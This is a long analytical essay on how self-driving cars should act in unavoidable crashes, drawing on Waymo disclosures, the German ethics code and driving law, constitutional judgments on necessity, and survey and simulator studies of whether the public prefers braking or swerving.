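Gerdes's moral argument works best when someone in the road has breached a duty. It fits the case of the three students who jump over a wall, but not that of the two pedestrians blown into the lane by a gust of wind. It also doesn't fit the case of a car whose brakes fail as six people cross on green, where the car is at fault.

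The proposal still gives an answer in these cases, because D'Amato and colleagues' definition of an imminent hazard includes dangers from falling objects, animals and the car's own failures. The car would hit the six people crossing on green, because the bystander is still outside the conflict. In practice, the rule protects whoever is not yet in the car's path, much like Foot's negative rights, and it has the same problem with a car sliding on ice towards the pavement.

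One reply is to defend the rule without relying on wrongdoing. D'Amato and colleagues also argue that their rule contains a crash by not drawing in new people, which applies no matter who caused the crash. Containing a crash is useful when injuries are hard to predict, but it is a poor reason to hit six blameless people if the software can tell that swerving would do much less harm.

Another reply is to minimise total harm whenever nobody in the road is responsible. This would handle the brake failure and the wind better, but the car would have to judge responsibility in an emergency, which the duty-of-care proposal was meant to avoid. A limited version might work, since a car can more easily detect that its own brakes have failed or that pedestrians have a green light than work out why somebody ran.

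### What driverless taxi operators disclose

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published a good deal about emergency manoeuvres, mostly on how it tests them. Waymo (2022) described tests in which its car must brake or swerve urgently because of other people's behaviour, and compared the results with human driving.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a computer model of a careful and competent human driver. ReD updates its predictions as a situation develops and selects braking, swerving or both. It runs without hand-written rules, so Waymo expects to be able to use it on thousands of test scenarios. ReD is a benchmark for evaluating a self-driving car and doesn't control it.

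*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a related model of human drivers. In simulations with another vehicle ahead, the model tended to brake at low speeds and often swerved at higher ones, sometimes while braking. When very little time was left, it tended to swerve because hard braking would achieve little. According to the paper, these predictions still need testing against human behaviour. They also don't show what a careful driver would do if swerving endangered someone else.

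Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo described how its driving software combines fast and slow AI components to predict what other road users will do. The description was part of an effort to build trust after several incidents in which pets died.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, reconstructs the crash from video. The girl got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and ran between it and a large SUV into the road. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with the right side of its front, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She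 had minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact at under 6 mph (10 km/h). According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk of serious injury is about 3 percent at the lower speed and 9 percent at the higher. The curve covers people aged 16 and over, so it is only a rough guide for a child. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports the company's position that the car performed exactly as planned.

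The collision doesn't show which rule the car was following, because injury minimisation, the lane rule and the duty of care would all have favoured braking. The car had a queue of vehicles on its left and the girl was running towards its right, so swerving either way would have helped little.

The investigation by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, is mostly about whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, how the software is meant to behave in such areas, and what the car did after the impact (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Caution before an emergency may well matter more than the choice of manoeuvre, because at a lower speed the car might have been able to stop.

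Other crash reports also give little information about the software's choices. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that braked from 35 mph to 4 mph after a teenager opened a door, but still ran over his foot. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report on a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach. The report gives the movements of everyone involved, the point of contact and the injuries, but doesn't list any other manoeuvres the software considered.

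Waymo also reports that, across all its locations, its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82 percent below its benchmark, and its rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse was 92 percent below. These figures are compatible with either family of rules, because a car that prevents most emergencies could still drive onto the pavement in one of the few that remain.

None of these disclosures explains what a Waymo car would do if every path led to a collision with a person. It is unknown whether the software adds up expected harm, ranks rules or relies on learned behaviour without an explicit rule for such cases. It is also unknown whether the car may drive onto the pavement in an emergency, how it would treat a bystander there, and whether it gives its passengers priority.

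Regulators could find this out without waiting for a crash by asking operators to simulate the six-pedestrian case and its variants. Operators would record the paths the software considered and the reasons or scores behind its choice. According to the NHTSA document, an estimated 3,067 vehicles used the same generation of Waymo software as the car in Santa Monica, so one set of tests would cover the whole fleet.

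## The German ethics code and the 2021 driving law

Germany was the first country to pass a comprehensive law for self-driving cars on public roads. The law has a clause on unavoidable accidents, which grew out of the work of an ethics commission that the transport minister appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The rules are not binding, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017), but parliament later turned parts of them into law.

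### Rules for unavoidable accidents

The commission's main answer to dilemmas is to prevent them. Under Rule 5, cars should drive so defensively that critical situations don't arise. In the six-pedestrian case, a car travelling at 40 km/h instead of 50, with the same brakes and reaction time, would stop in 9.9 m, just short of the pedestrians.

When an accident can't be avoided, Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission knew this could go wrong, for example if a car damaged a road tanker to avoid injuring someone and caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule because engineers can program it and it gives a good result in most cases.

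Rule 8 covers choices between one human life and another. The commission says these choices depend so much on the situation that nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Even if that is true, the car will still do something when it reaches the six pedestrians, as Gerdes points out in criticising RSS.

Rule 9 comes closest to telling engineers what to do:

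- The software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Parties involved in generating mobility risks must not sacrifice parties who are not involved.

The ban on personal features is clear, and it rules out some of the criteria in Ethical Valence Theory, such as age group and gender. It doesn't help with the six-pedestrian case, where the other three parts conflict.

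### Counting without offsetting

The allowance for reducing injuries favours the swerve, but the ban on offsetting victims seems to forbid it. The Ethics Commission defends the allowance with an argument much like Gogoll and Müller's. When engineers write the software, nobody knows whom it will harm. If the software reduces every road user's risk equally, it was also in the interest of the people it later harms. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's risk of infection.

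Reducing risk "in equal measure" is a much stricter condition than reducing average risk. A newspaper seller who stands at a pavement kiosk all day and hardly ever crosses the road is safer if cars brake in their lane, like the careful pedestrian for whom the contract argument failed. Cars that swerve would therefore fail the commission's condition, even if they made most people safer.

The commission also suggests that such programming should rank damage to property as preferable to injury, and injury as preferable to death. If this ranking is strict, it can reverse the result when the numbers are close. With three people in the lane, swerving leads to fewer expected serious injuries than braking (0.4 versus 0.6) but more expected deaths (0.04 versus about 0.03), so a car that put avoiding deaths first would brake.

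The commission defends this kind of programming but refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classifies every killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as wrong. It adds that the answer may be different when several lives are already under immediate threat, since it seems reasonable to choose the option that kills the fewest people. The members couldn't agree on this and recommended further study. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, finds these passages confusing, with some reason.

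They make more sense if the code is read as Hübner and White's mixed rule, under which the car may count only people already in danger. If the six were spread across the lane, the car would be allowed to steer slightly within it to hit two of them instead of all six, but not to swerve onto the pavement.

### Who is "non-involved"?

The ban on sacrificing non-involved parties would support the same result if the bystander clearly counted as non-involved. But the commission doesn't define the term, and its wording allows several readings.

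| Who is involved in generating the risk | Who is non-involved | Effect in the six-pedestrian case |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who use, make or operate the car | all seven pedestrians | none, since either manoeuvre hits non-involved people |
| Everyone taking part in traffic, including on the pavement | nobody | none |
| Everyone on the roadway | the bystander | brake |
| Everyone already in the car's path | the bystander | brake |

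The last reading fits the commission's remarks about lives under immediate threat, but it fits the rule's wording poorly, because a pedestrian crossing on green may be in the car's path without having generated any risk.

Another possible reading comes from a passage on whether cars should protect their own occupants, where the commission repeats the ban and says that no one has a duty to give up their life for others. There, the ban seems to mean that a car may not save its passenger by running over a bystander. If that is its only purpose, it does not apply to an empty car.

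### The hijacked airliner

The ban on offsetting victims derives from constitutional law. Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

The first article of the German constitution, the Basic Law, protects human dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court takes this to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. The court reasoned that if the state killed the helpless passengers of a hijacked plane to save others, it would be using them as a means and denying the value that every human being has.

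The court considered and rejected several defences of the law:

- *Passengers accept the risk when they board.* The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- *They will die in a few minutes anyway.* The court replied that a life has the same protection however little of it is left, and that officials could seldom be sure that the passengers were doomed.
- *The state must protect the people on the ground.* It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

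The court judged a plane with only the attackers on board differently, because shooting it down would hold them responsible for a plan they could abandon at any time. This reasoning resembles Kauppinen's idea of liability to harm, but it gives little support to hitting careless pedestrians. Like Kauppinen's racing students, the six people in the road threaten nobody, and with the car 10 metres away they can no longer avert the danger.

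### Does the judgment cover crash software?

The commission thinks lawmakers should respect the judgment, but it considers crash software different because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write it. This difference is smaller than it looks, because Parliament didn't know who would be on a hijacked plane when it passed the Aviation Security Act, and the court still struck the power down. In both cases, a general rule is written first and later applied to particular people, such as the passengers on one flight or a bystander the car has just detected.

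Kirchmair puts more weight on probability. Shooting down an airliner kills almost everyone on board, whereas a swerving car exposes someone to a risk. In the six-pedestrian case, the bystander's risk of death is about 4 percent. Kirchmair therefore describes the car as comparing probabilities of avoiding harm rather than lives. But this is a difference of degree, since a bystander hit at 80 km/h would have about a 95 percent risk of serious or fatal injury on Monfort and Mueller's curve.

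Kirchmair also suggests that road users form a community of shared danger, unlike the passengers on a plane and the people in the stadium it is heading for. The rest of the argument is the same as the contract argument, and it also fails for the newspaper seller.

The court did not accept that the passengers could be killed because they would die anyway, which makes it harder to defend choosing by the number of lives saved. It protected people who probably had minutes to live, and the bystander, who would be unharmed if the car braked, seems to have an even stronger claim to protection. The court's reasoning also casts doubt on the commission's tentative exception for lives already under threat, because everyone in the hijacking case, on the plane and on the ground, is already under threat.

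A law that required cars to steer towards smaller groups would therefore risk being unconstitutional. The court did not directly rule on what a private manufacturer may program. But it also barred parliament from classifying the killing of innocent passengers as lawful, and a public authority that approved software with such a steering rule might be doing something similar.

### Necessity as a defence

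The court left open whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. Criminal lawyers distinguish between a justification, which makes an act lawful, and an excuse, which leaves the act unlawful but frees the person from blame. In 1951 the German lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight wagon from the path of a passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official wasn't culpable. The Ethics Commission similarly holds that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable.

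An excuse of this kind covers what a person did under extreme pressure, so it gives a programmer little guidance. Kirchmair adds that a criminal court decides afterwards whether to punish one individual, while crash software needs a general rule in advance. The official's innocence therefore doesn't show that cars should be programmed to act the same way.

The commission compares manufacturers' liability for crash software with their liability for airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates incorrectly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to minimise such risks. This standard gives companies a reason to keep total injuries low, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on offsetting victims against one another.

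English law treats necessity as a justification but has been very reluctant to accept it for killing. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court rejected this defence from two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. In *Re A* (2001), judges allowed doctors to separate conjoined twins although this was certain to kill the weaker one. Without the operation, both girls would soon have died. Lord Justice Brooke stressed that the weaker twin was preventing her sister's survival and would not have lived long in any case.

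The bystander on the pavement isn't preventing anyone's survival and isn't about to die. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio concludes from these cases that it seems unacceptable to program a car to hit people who would otherwise not be involved in the accident.

Geoff Keeling objects that people who believe in counting have no reason to accept this, and looks for a principle that they and their opponents could share. Under his principle, a manoeuvre is justified, other things being equal, if it leaves nobody worse off than any alternative would and makes somebody better off. For example, a self-driving car comes round a bend and meets a speeding car head-on. If it brakes, its passenger and the other driver will probably both die, but if it leaves the road, only its passenger will.

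In the six-pedestrian case, braking is better for the bystander and swerving is better for the six, so the principle favours neither. It does favour steering within the lane to hit two of the six instead of all of them, as long as the risk to those two stays at 0.2. If steering raised their risk to 0.25, the principle would no longer apply, even though total expected harm would fall from 1.2 to 0.5.

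The principle is modest, but it permits more than German constitutional law does. It would apparently justify shooting down the airliner if its passengers were certain to die anyway. Brooke himself used the example of a pilotless plane, running out of fuel and heading for a town, to explain why the twins' case differed from the sailors'.

### The accident-avoidance clause

The 2021 act leaves most of these questions open. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), became law almost unchanged. Under its section 1e, every self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system that

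- is designed to avoid and reduce harm,
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests if it can't avoid harming one or another of them, with human life as the highest priority, and
- applies no further weighting by personal characteristics if it can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

The clause doesn't forbid counting the people in the lane. Their number isn't a personal characteristic of any of them, and a car that must "reduce harm" seems to have a reason to swerve. But the act doesn't require the car to protect the larger group. The clause omits both the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of non-involved parties. Kirchmair reports that most German legal scholars find a strict ban on offsetting lives in the Basic Law, which an ordinary statute can't override.

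The same paragraph of the bill requires the car to obey the traffic rules for drivers, which normally keep cars off the pavement. It doesn't rank this duty against the duty to reduce harm (in the terms of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, the two rules are unordered), so the text alone doesn't settle the six-pedestrian case.

The scope of the ban on personal characteristics is also unclear. Standing on the pavement or crossing against a red light is a matter of position or behaviour, so it may be lawful for the Munich planner to give less weight to people responsible for the danger. A motorcycle helmet is harder to classify because it isn't part of the rider's physical constitution but is still a fact about the rider rather than the traffic situation.

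The bill does mention uninvolved people elsewhere, in a provision on manoeuvres sent by a remote human supervisor. The car must not carry out such a manoeuvre if it would endanger people taking part in traffic or uninvolved people. The contrast suggests that "uninvolved" means not taking part in traffic, which would include a customer at a café table but might not include someone walking along the pavement. The distinction has no effect here, because the provision protects both groups.

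### What the approval rules add

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree that parliament last amended in May 2026, sets out how manufacturers get their cars approved. It requires a car to detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects, then weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected and brake or swerve accordingly. This resembles comparing the expected harm of each path, but the decree gives no scale for the comparison, and the result must still comply with the act.

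The rules are more definite about passengers. After a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first, the government added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it must not give the people outside lower priority. In the variant with a concrete wall, the car therefore must not favour its passenger over the six pedestrians. Giving all seven people equal weight would lead it to hit the wall only if it may compare the number of lives at risk. Otherwise, equal weight doesn't settle the choice.

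The decree also lets the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the authority that approves the cars, examine such choices. Manufacturers must submit a catalogue of test scenarios and, during later checks, give the authority access to their software and algorithms on request. The 2021 bill requires the car's keeper to store data from accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The authority could use these powers to find out what a car would do in the six-pedestrian case, even though the law doesn't specify the right answer.

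### Kirchmair's case for deciding by law

Kirchmair objects that this silence leaves decisions about life and death to manufacturers. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and states must take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers they know about. Kirchmair infers that they must regulate dilemmas too, and argues that no option is neutral. The state is responsible for deaths in the smaller group if the law requires cars to save the larger one, and it lets more people die than necessary if the law forbids comparing numbers. Choosing at random would also lead to more deaths over time than saving the larger group.

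On this view, Article 2 neither requires nor forbids cars to protect the larger group. The article lists a few situations in which the state may use lethal force, such as defending someone against violence, and none of them fits a traffic accident. Kirchmair looks for support in a 2011 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on a siege in a Moscow theatre. The court accepted the Russian authorities' use of a gas that affected both the terrorists and their hostages, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. The precedent is weak because the gas was also meant to save the hostages, as Kirchmair concedes, while the bystander on the pavement gains nothing from the swerve.

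Other lawyers reach different conclusions. Iris Eisenberger, writing about Austria, argues from the same article that no algorithm may contain the option of killing the smallest number of people. Eric Hilgendorf, who led the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, takes a position in between. He holds that killing an innocent person is always unlawful, but that there is still a duty to keep deaths as low as possible.

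Kirchmair's demand for a legislative decision is more convincing than the case for injury minimisation. Software needs exact instructions, and manufacturers can interpret "reduce harm" in ways that lead to opposite manoeuvres. Parliament could remove that uncertainty by choosing either injury minimisation or rule-based priority.

### European rules and the experts' advice

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles has the same gap. Kirchmair quotes it as requiring the car to brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users. Whether "minimise" includes steering towards a smaller group is a matter of interpretation.

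| | German ethics code | German act and decree | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing by personal features | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Giving people outside lower priority than occupants | forbidden if it sacrifices non-involved people | forbidden | forbidden |
| Steering towards the smaller group | disputed | not addressed | not addressed |
| Vulnerability of road users | a reason to drive defensively | not in the accident clause | to be taken into account |

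The UN's R157 is clearer, since its collision condition rules out the swerve. But it covers only automated lane keeping. An amendment that took effect in 2023 extended it to speeds of up to 130 km/h on motorways, where a bystander on a pavement is not a concern. In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on such dilemmas in the United States.

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), experts advising the European Commission deliberately offered no concrete solution for every dilemma and stressed the need to involve the public. According to Kirchmair, they did so because they thought it could be difficult for a car to switch from ordinary risk minimisation to a special mode for dilemmas.

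This approach treats a dilemma as an extreme case of the risk management that a car does all the time. It suits planners that score every path in the same way, but it makes the ban on offsetting victims harder to apply. Suppose a car drives between six people on one side and one person on the other. If it keeps slightly closer to the one person, it raises that person's risk from one in a million to three in a million and lowers the risk to each of the six from three in a million to one in a million. The total risk falls from 19 in a million to 9 in a million. Few people would call this sacrificing anyone. In the six-pedestrian case, the car makes the same kind of trade with risks of 0.2 and 0.4, and many German lawyers would call that unconstitutional. Neither the ethics code nor the 2021 act specifies where between these two cases acceptable risk management becomes forbidden offsetting.

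## What people choose in surveys and driving simulations

The German ethics code and the 2021 act leave open whether a car may steer towards the smaller group. Psychologists have tested versions of this choice on the public, and most people steer towards the smaller group, even onto a pavement. Other studies suggest that people prefer the car to brake in its lane, but most of these involve one person on each side.

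### Driving onto the pavement

The experiment closest to the six-pedestrian case took place in virtual reality. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, analysed the choices of 189 people, mostly students, in a simulated car that moved at a constant 36 km/h and that they could steer but not brake. In six trials the car headed for a group of two to seven adults on a one-lane street, and participants could spare the group only by driving onto the pavement and hitting one person there. They had four seconds to decide, and the screen went black just before the collision.

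About 85 percent of participants drove onto the pavement, hitting a single bystander, to spare a group of two, and about 92 percent did so for three or more. Only 2.6 percent, or five people, never did. In similar trials where the single person stood in a second traffic lane, participants hit that person 95.4 percent of the time, so being on the pavement gave the bystander very little extra protection. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* reports the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

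The small difference between 85 and 92 percent is what a weighted sum would produce. Suppose that everyone the car hits suffers the same expected harm *h*, and that a participant gives driving onto the pavement a penalty *k*. This person swerves to spare *n* people if

*n × h > h + k*

which is true when *k* is less than (*n* − 1) × *h*. Someone who stays on the road for two people but swerves for three must have a penalty between *h* and 2*h*. Few participants seem to have had a penalty that high. For most of them, keeping off the pavement was worth less than preventing one person's injuries.

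This is weaker evidence against the lane rule than it looks, because both that rule and the duty of care require the car to brake as hard as it can. The trials instead resemble the variant with failed brakes, which is the hardest one for the lane rule. Participants could see 55 metres ahead, and a real car travelling at 36 km/h would stop in about 8 metres with the brakes assumed in the six-pedestrian case.

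The trials also included no reason for the group to be standing in the road. Someone who would refuse to steer towards Kauppinen's man on the footpath to save three racing students might still do so to save people who could be in the road through no fault of their own. Bergmann and colleagues recognise that it seems unfair for a person on the pavement to suffer for other people's carelessness, and want further trials that make the carelessness explicit.

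### Watching instead of steering

People who only watch such a crash give similar answers. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019), 184 people watched virtual-reality animations in which a car hit either people on the road or fewer people on the pavement (two versus one, or four versus two). Participants then chose the more acceptable outcome. The estimated probability of choosing the swerve onto the pavement was 0.84.

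A second experiment, held online with 368 people, separated the effect of the number of pedestrians from the effect of where the car would swerve. The car was heading for one to four pedestrians and could swerve into a single person, who was either on another road or on a pavement. When only one pedestrian was in the car's path, almost nobody wanted it to swerve. As that number grew, the probability of preferring the swerve rose to nearly 1. Overall, the probability was 0.88 for swerving onto another road and 0.76 for swerving onto a pavement.

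These participants gave people on the pavement some protection, but their answers again fit a weighted sum with a small penalty for driving onto the pavement better than any strict ranking. If they had ranked staying off the pavement first, the size of the group wouldn't have mattered. If they had ranked minimising harm first, the pavement would have mattered only when the numbers were equal, but Kallioinen and colleagues found no sign that its effect depended on the numbers.

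People also seem to consider how badly somebody would be hurt, which is closer to minimising injury than to counting the people at risk. In another of the virtual-reality scenes, the car could spare two pedestrians by endangering its two occupants. Nearly everyone preferred this when it meant hitting a parked van, but only about half did when it meant going over a cliff. Bergmann and colleagues found that 62 percent of their participants spared a kneeling man rather than a standing one, perhaps because the kneeling man's head was lower.

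### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans in 2015. In the first, 76 percent of the 182 respondents thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 respondents, average approval of the sacrifice was 23 percent when it would save a single pedestrian.

Far fewer people wanted to own such a car. In a survey of 259 people, some participants imagined riding with a family member. They rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. People were also reluctant to have the government require the sacrifice. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

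This reluctance, often cited as an obstacle to injury minimisation, has little to do with the six-pedestrian case, in which the car is empty. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well as a moral choice, as a choice for other people's cars and as a choice for the participant's own. An algorithm that killed the passenger to save ten had a median score of 50 on the first two questions but only 33 on the third. People were put off by the prospect of their own death and did not similarly object to a car that chose by the number of pedestrians it would hit.

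People behaved more generously in the simulator. When participants in Bergmann and colleagues' study could spare a group only by driving into a chasm, 52 percent did so for two people and about 70 percent for five or more. About 39 percent sacrificed themselves every time and 20 percent never did. The participants were in no physical danger, and some would probably choose differently if they were.

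### What "equal treatment" means

The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018. According to Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, it collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries or regions. Participants preferred to spare the larger number of people and to spare people who were obeying the law. These preferences conflict if the six pedestrians are jaywalking, and the separate averages for each preference don't determine which should prevail.

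The Moral Machine also forced visitors to choose between two outcomes. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating the possible victims equally, and many people chose it. In one study, for example, 77 percent did so when the choice was between a young and an old person.

Paulo and colleagues argue that "equally" is too vague to program. They think people who choose this option want the car to be impartial, ignoring personal characteristics such as age and gender. But an impartial car still needs a rule for deciding what to do. It could stay on course, choose at random, take turns between the options or save the larger number. These rules are all impartial, but they can lead to different deaths. Suppose a car is about to kill a mother and her child, and could save one by swerving left or the other by swerving right. A rule of staying on course would kill both, which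 is worse than either swerve. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, so that the car first limits itself to the options that save the most lives and then chooses between them at random.

Researchers tested three impartial rules on 102 people. In each dilemma, a car with faulty brakes had to kill one of two people, who differed in age, gender or social status. Participants could name a victim or choose one of the rules.

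| Impartial rule on offer | Share of answers choosing it |
|---|---|
| Stay on course | 76% |
| Choose at random | 67% |
| Alternate between the two victims | 61% |

Earlier researchers had mostly interpreted the wish for equal treatment as a preference for random choice. Paulo and colleagues suggest that staying on course was more popular because nobody has to deliberately decide to kill someone. But every dilemma had one person on each side, so the result doesn't show that people would want the car to stay on course towards six. Wanting impartiality doesn't settle the six-pedestrian case either, since the car can count people without considering their personal characteristics.

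### When nobody knows what will happen

In all the experiments above, participants knew whom the car would hit. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people in which staying in the lane and swerving could each lead to a collision with another road user. Participants were told how likely a collision was in some cases but not in others. According to the transport website Mobility Lab, the people at risk were a pedestrian on a crossing and a bystander on the pavement.

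Participants' choices varied considerably with the likelihood of a collision when they knew it, and varied less when they didn't. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimise expected loss. For instance, if braking had a 60 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian and swerving had a 40 percent chance of hitting the bystander just as hard, a car that minimised injury would swerve, but someone who preferred the default might still want it to brake.

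Mobility Lab summarises the result as a preference for staying in the lane "even if more people will die". That goes too far if it suggests that participants chose between a larger and a smaller group, because they compared the chances of hitting a road user on either side.

The second experiment asked about a car that had already hit someone. Knowing that a decision turned out badly can make it look worse than it was. Meder and colleagues found that this effect was smaller for the emergency stop than for the swerve. A manufacturer may therefore find it easier to defend a car that hit someone after braking than one that hit someone after swerving, even if both decisions were sensible given the information available to the software.

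### A discussion among five people

For the master's thesis *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, Saarinen (2024) interviewed five Finnish speakers about crash dilemmas and then had them discuss the same dilemmas as a group. In one, three pedestrians are using a crossing that is missing from the car's map because road workers painted it the day before. The car can't stop in time, so it can either hit the three, seriously injuring at least some of them, or swerve onto the pavement and possibly injure one bystander.

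Three of the five participants wanted the car to hit the three pedestrians, so that the harm would be confined to people already on the road. Nobody changed sides in the discussion. One of the five feared that "traffic as a whole would become totally unpredictable" if a car could hit anyone, whatever they were doing. The pedestrians were using a crossing, so the majority's choice wasn't based on carelessness. Their view resembles Lawlor's protection of places, although Lawlor also counts the crossing as a safe space.

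On other questions, participants changed their minds. Before the discussion, three of the five wanted the car to hit one pedestrian to save its three passengers, but afterwards all five would have sacrificed the passengers. Three had wanted to spare a child over an elderly person, but only one still did after the others objected to cars that rank people. Saarinen concludes that researchers should focus less on minimising harm and more on confining it and making cars predictable.

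Five people can't support such a general conclusion, but their answers are hard to dismiss as chance. If 92 percent of the public would swerve to save three people, at least three out of five randomly chosen people would refuse only about once in 200 tries. A more likely explanation is that Saarinen's participants were asked a different question. The interview form asked whether the car should be allowed to divert harm to the bystander "even though he was not part of the original situation", which states the fairness objection. Bergmann and colleagues' drivers were not given that objection. Saarinen also looked for people who were good at arguing and asked them to defend their answers.

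### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, report four experiments with a total of 1,390 people, in which a car had to kill either its passengers or the pedestrians in front of it. They randomly assigned each participant the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer.

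Participants in the pedestrian's position were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and those in the passenger's position were the least willing. As the number of people on one side grew, all three groups became more willing to save the larger number. Even most of those who imagined being the only passenger would die to save two or more pedestrians.

Participants might have said this only to look unselfish, so Mayer and colleagues checked in a fifth experiment with 1,380 people. Everyone imagined being a lone pedestrian and considered the statement that the car should sacrifice its five passengers to save them. One group answered directly. The others saw it together with a harmless statement, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether their answers to the two statements matched. Nobody could tell from this what an individual thought, but birth statistics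 made it possible to work out the share for the whole group. If a proportion *π* agrees with the selfish statement and 15.8 percent of people are born in those two months, the proportion whose answers match is

*π × 0.158 + (1 − π) × 0.842*

An estimate of *π* = 0.40, for example, corresponds to about 57 percent matching answers. The indirect method gave 40.1 percent and the direct question 41.0 percent, so a wish to look good doesn't seem to explain why most people say they would give up their own lives for five others. People may still be wrong about what they would accept in a real emergency.

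Mayer and colleagues always set passengers against pedestrians. When everyone at risk is on foot, as in the six-pedestrian case, self-interest seems to matter less. Kallioinen and colleagues showed some participants the pavement scene from the viewpoint of a person in the smaller group, who would be hit if the car swerved. These participants' judgements did not differ significantly from those of the others. In the online experiment, participants given a pedestrian's position were less willing than those in the position of observers or car occupants to have the car swerve when two people were in its path and one was to the side. Surprisingly, this was true even of participants in the position of one of the two people a swerve would save.

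### Why the answers differ

The next table compares the studies by the number of people on each side and by what participants knew about the outcome.

| Study | In the car's path | To the side | Outcome | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergmann and colleagues | 2 to 7 | 1 | certain collision | swerve |
| Kallioinen and colleagues, online | 1 | 1 | certain collision | stay |
| Kallioinen and colleagues, online | 2 to 4 | 1 | certain collision | swerve |
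| Meder and colleagues | 1 | 1 | known or unknown chances | stay as a default |
| Paulo and colleagues | 1 | 1 | certain death | stay on course, if offered as a rule |
| Saarinen | 3 | 1 | injury certain in the lane, possible on the pavement | stay (three of five people) |

Differences in the number of people at risk explain most of the apparent disagreement. People tend to want the car to stay on course when there is one person on each side, but to swerve when more people are in its path and a collision is certain. A person can hold both views without contradiction, and only Saarinen's group clearly departs from this pattern.

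Uncertainty explains some of the remaining support for the emergency stop. If nobody knows the chances of a collision, the expected injuries can't be compared, but braking at least reduces the speed of any impact. Someone who wants to minimise injuries could therefore prefer to stop. Uncertainty doesn't explain why people in Meder and colleagues' study also accept the stop when they know that swerving carries less expected harm, which is a departure from injury minimisation.

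In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) report that changing the available options and the time allowed also changes the results, and they warn against generalising from simpler surveys. They made an emergency stop impossible in their dilemmas, partly because earlier results suggested that people would otherwise choose it whatever the scene. They also let participants answer "no preference" and gave some of them only 15 seconds to respond.

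None of these experiments fully reproduces the six-pedestrian case. That would require a car that can brake, a higher risk for the bystander than for each of the six, and a reason for the six to be in the road. Researchers could then keep the risks the same and change only whether the six are crossing on a red light or a green one. If support for the swerve were much higher when they crossed on green, people would be responding to responsibility as well as to the number of people at risk.

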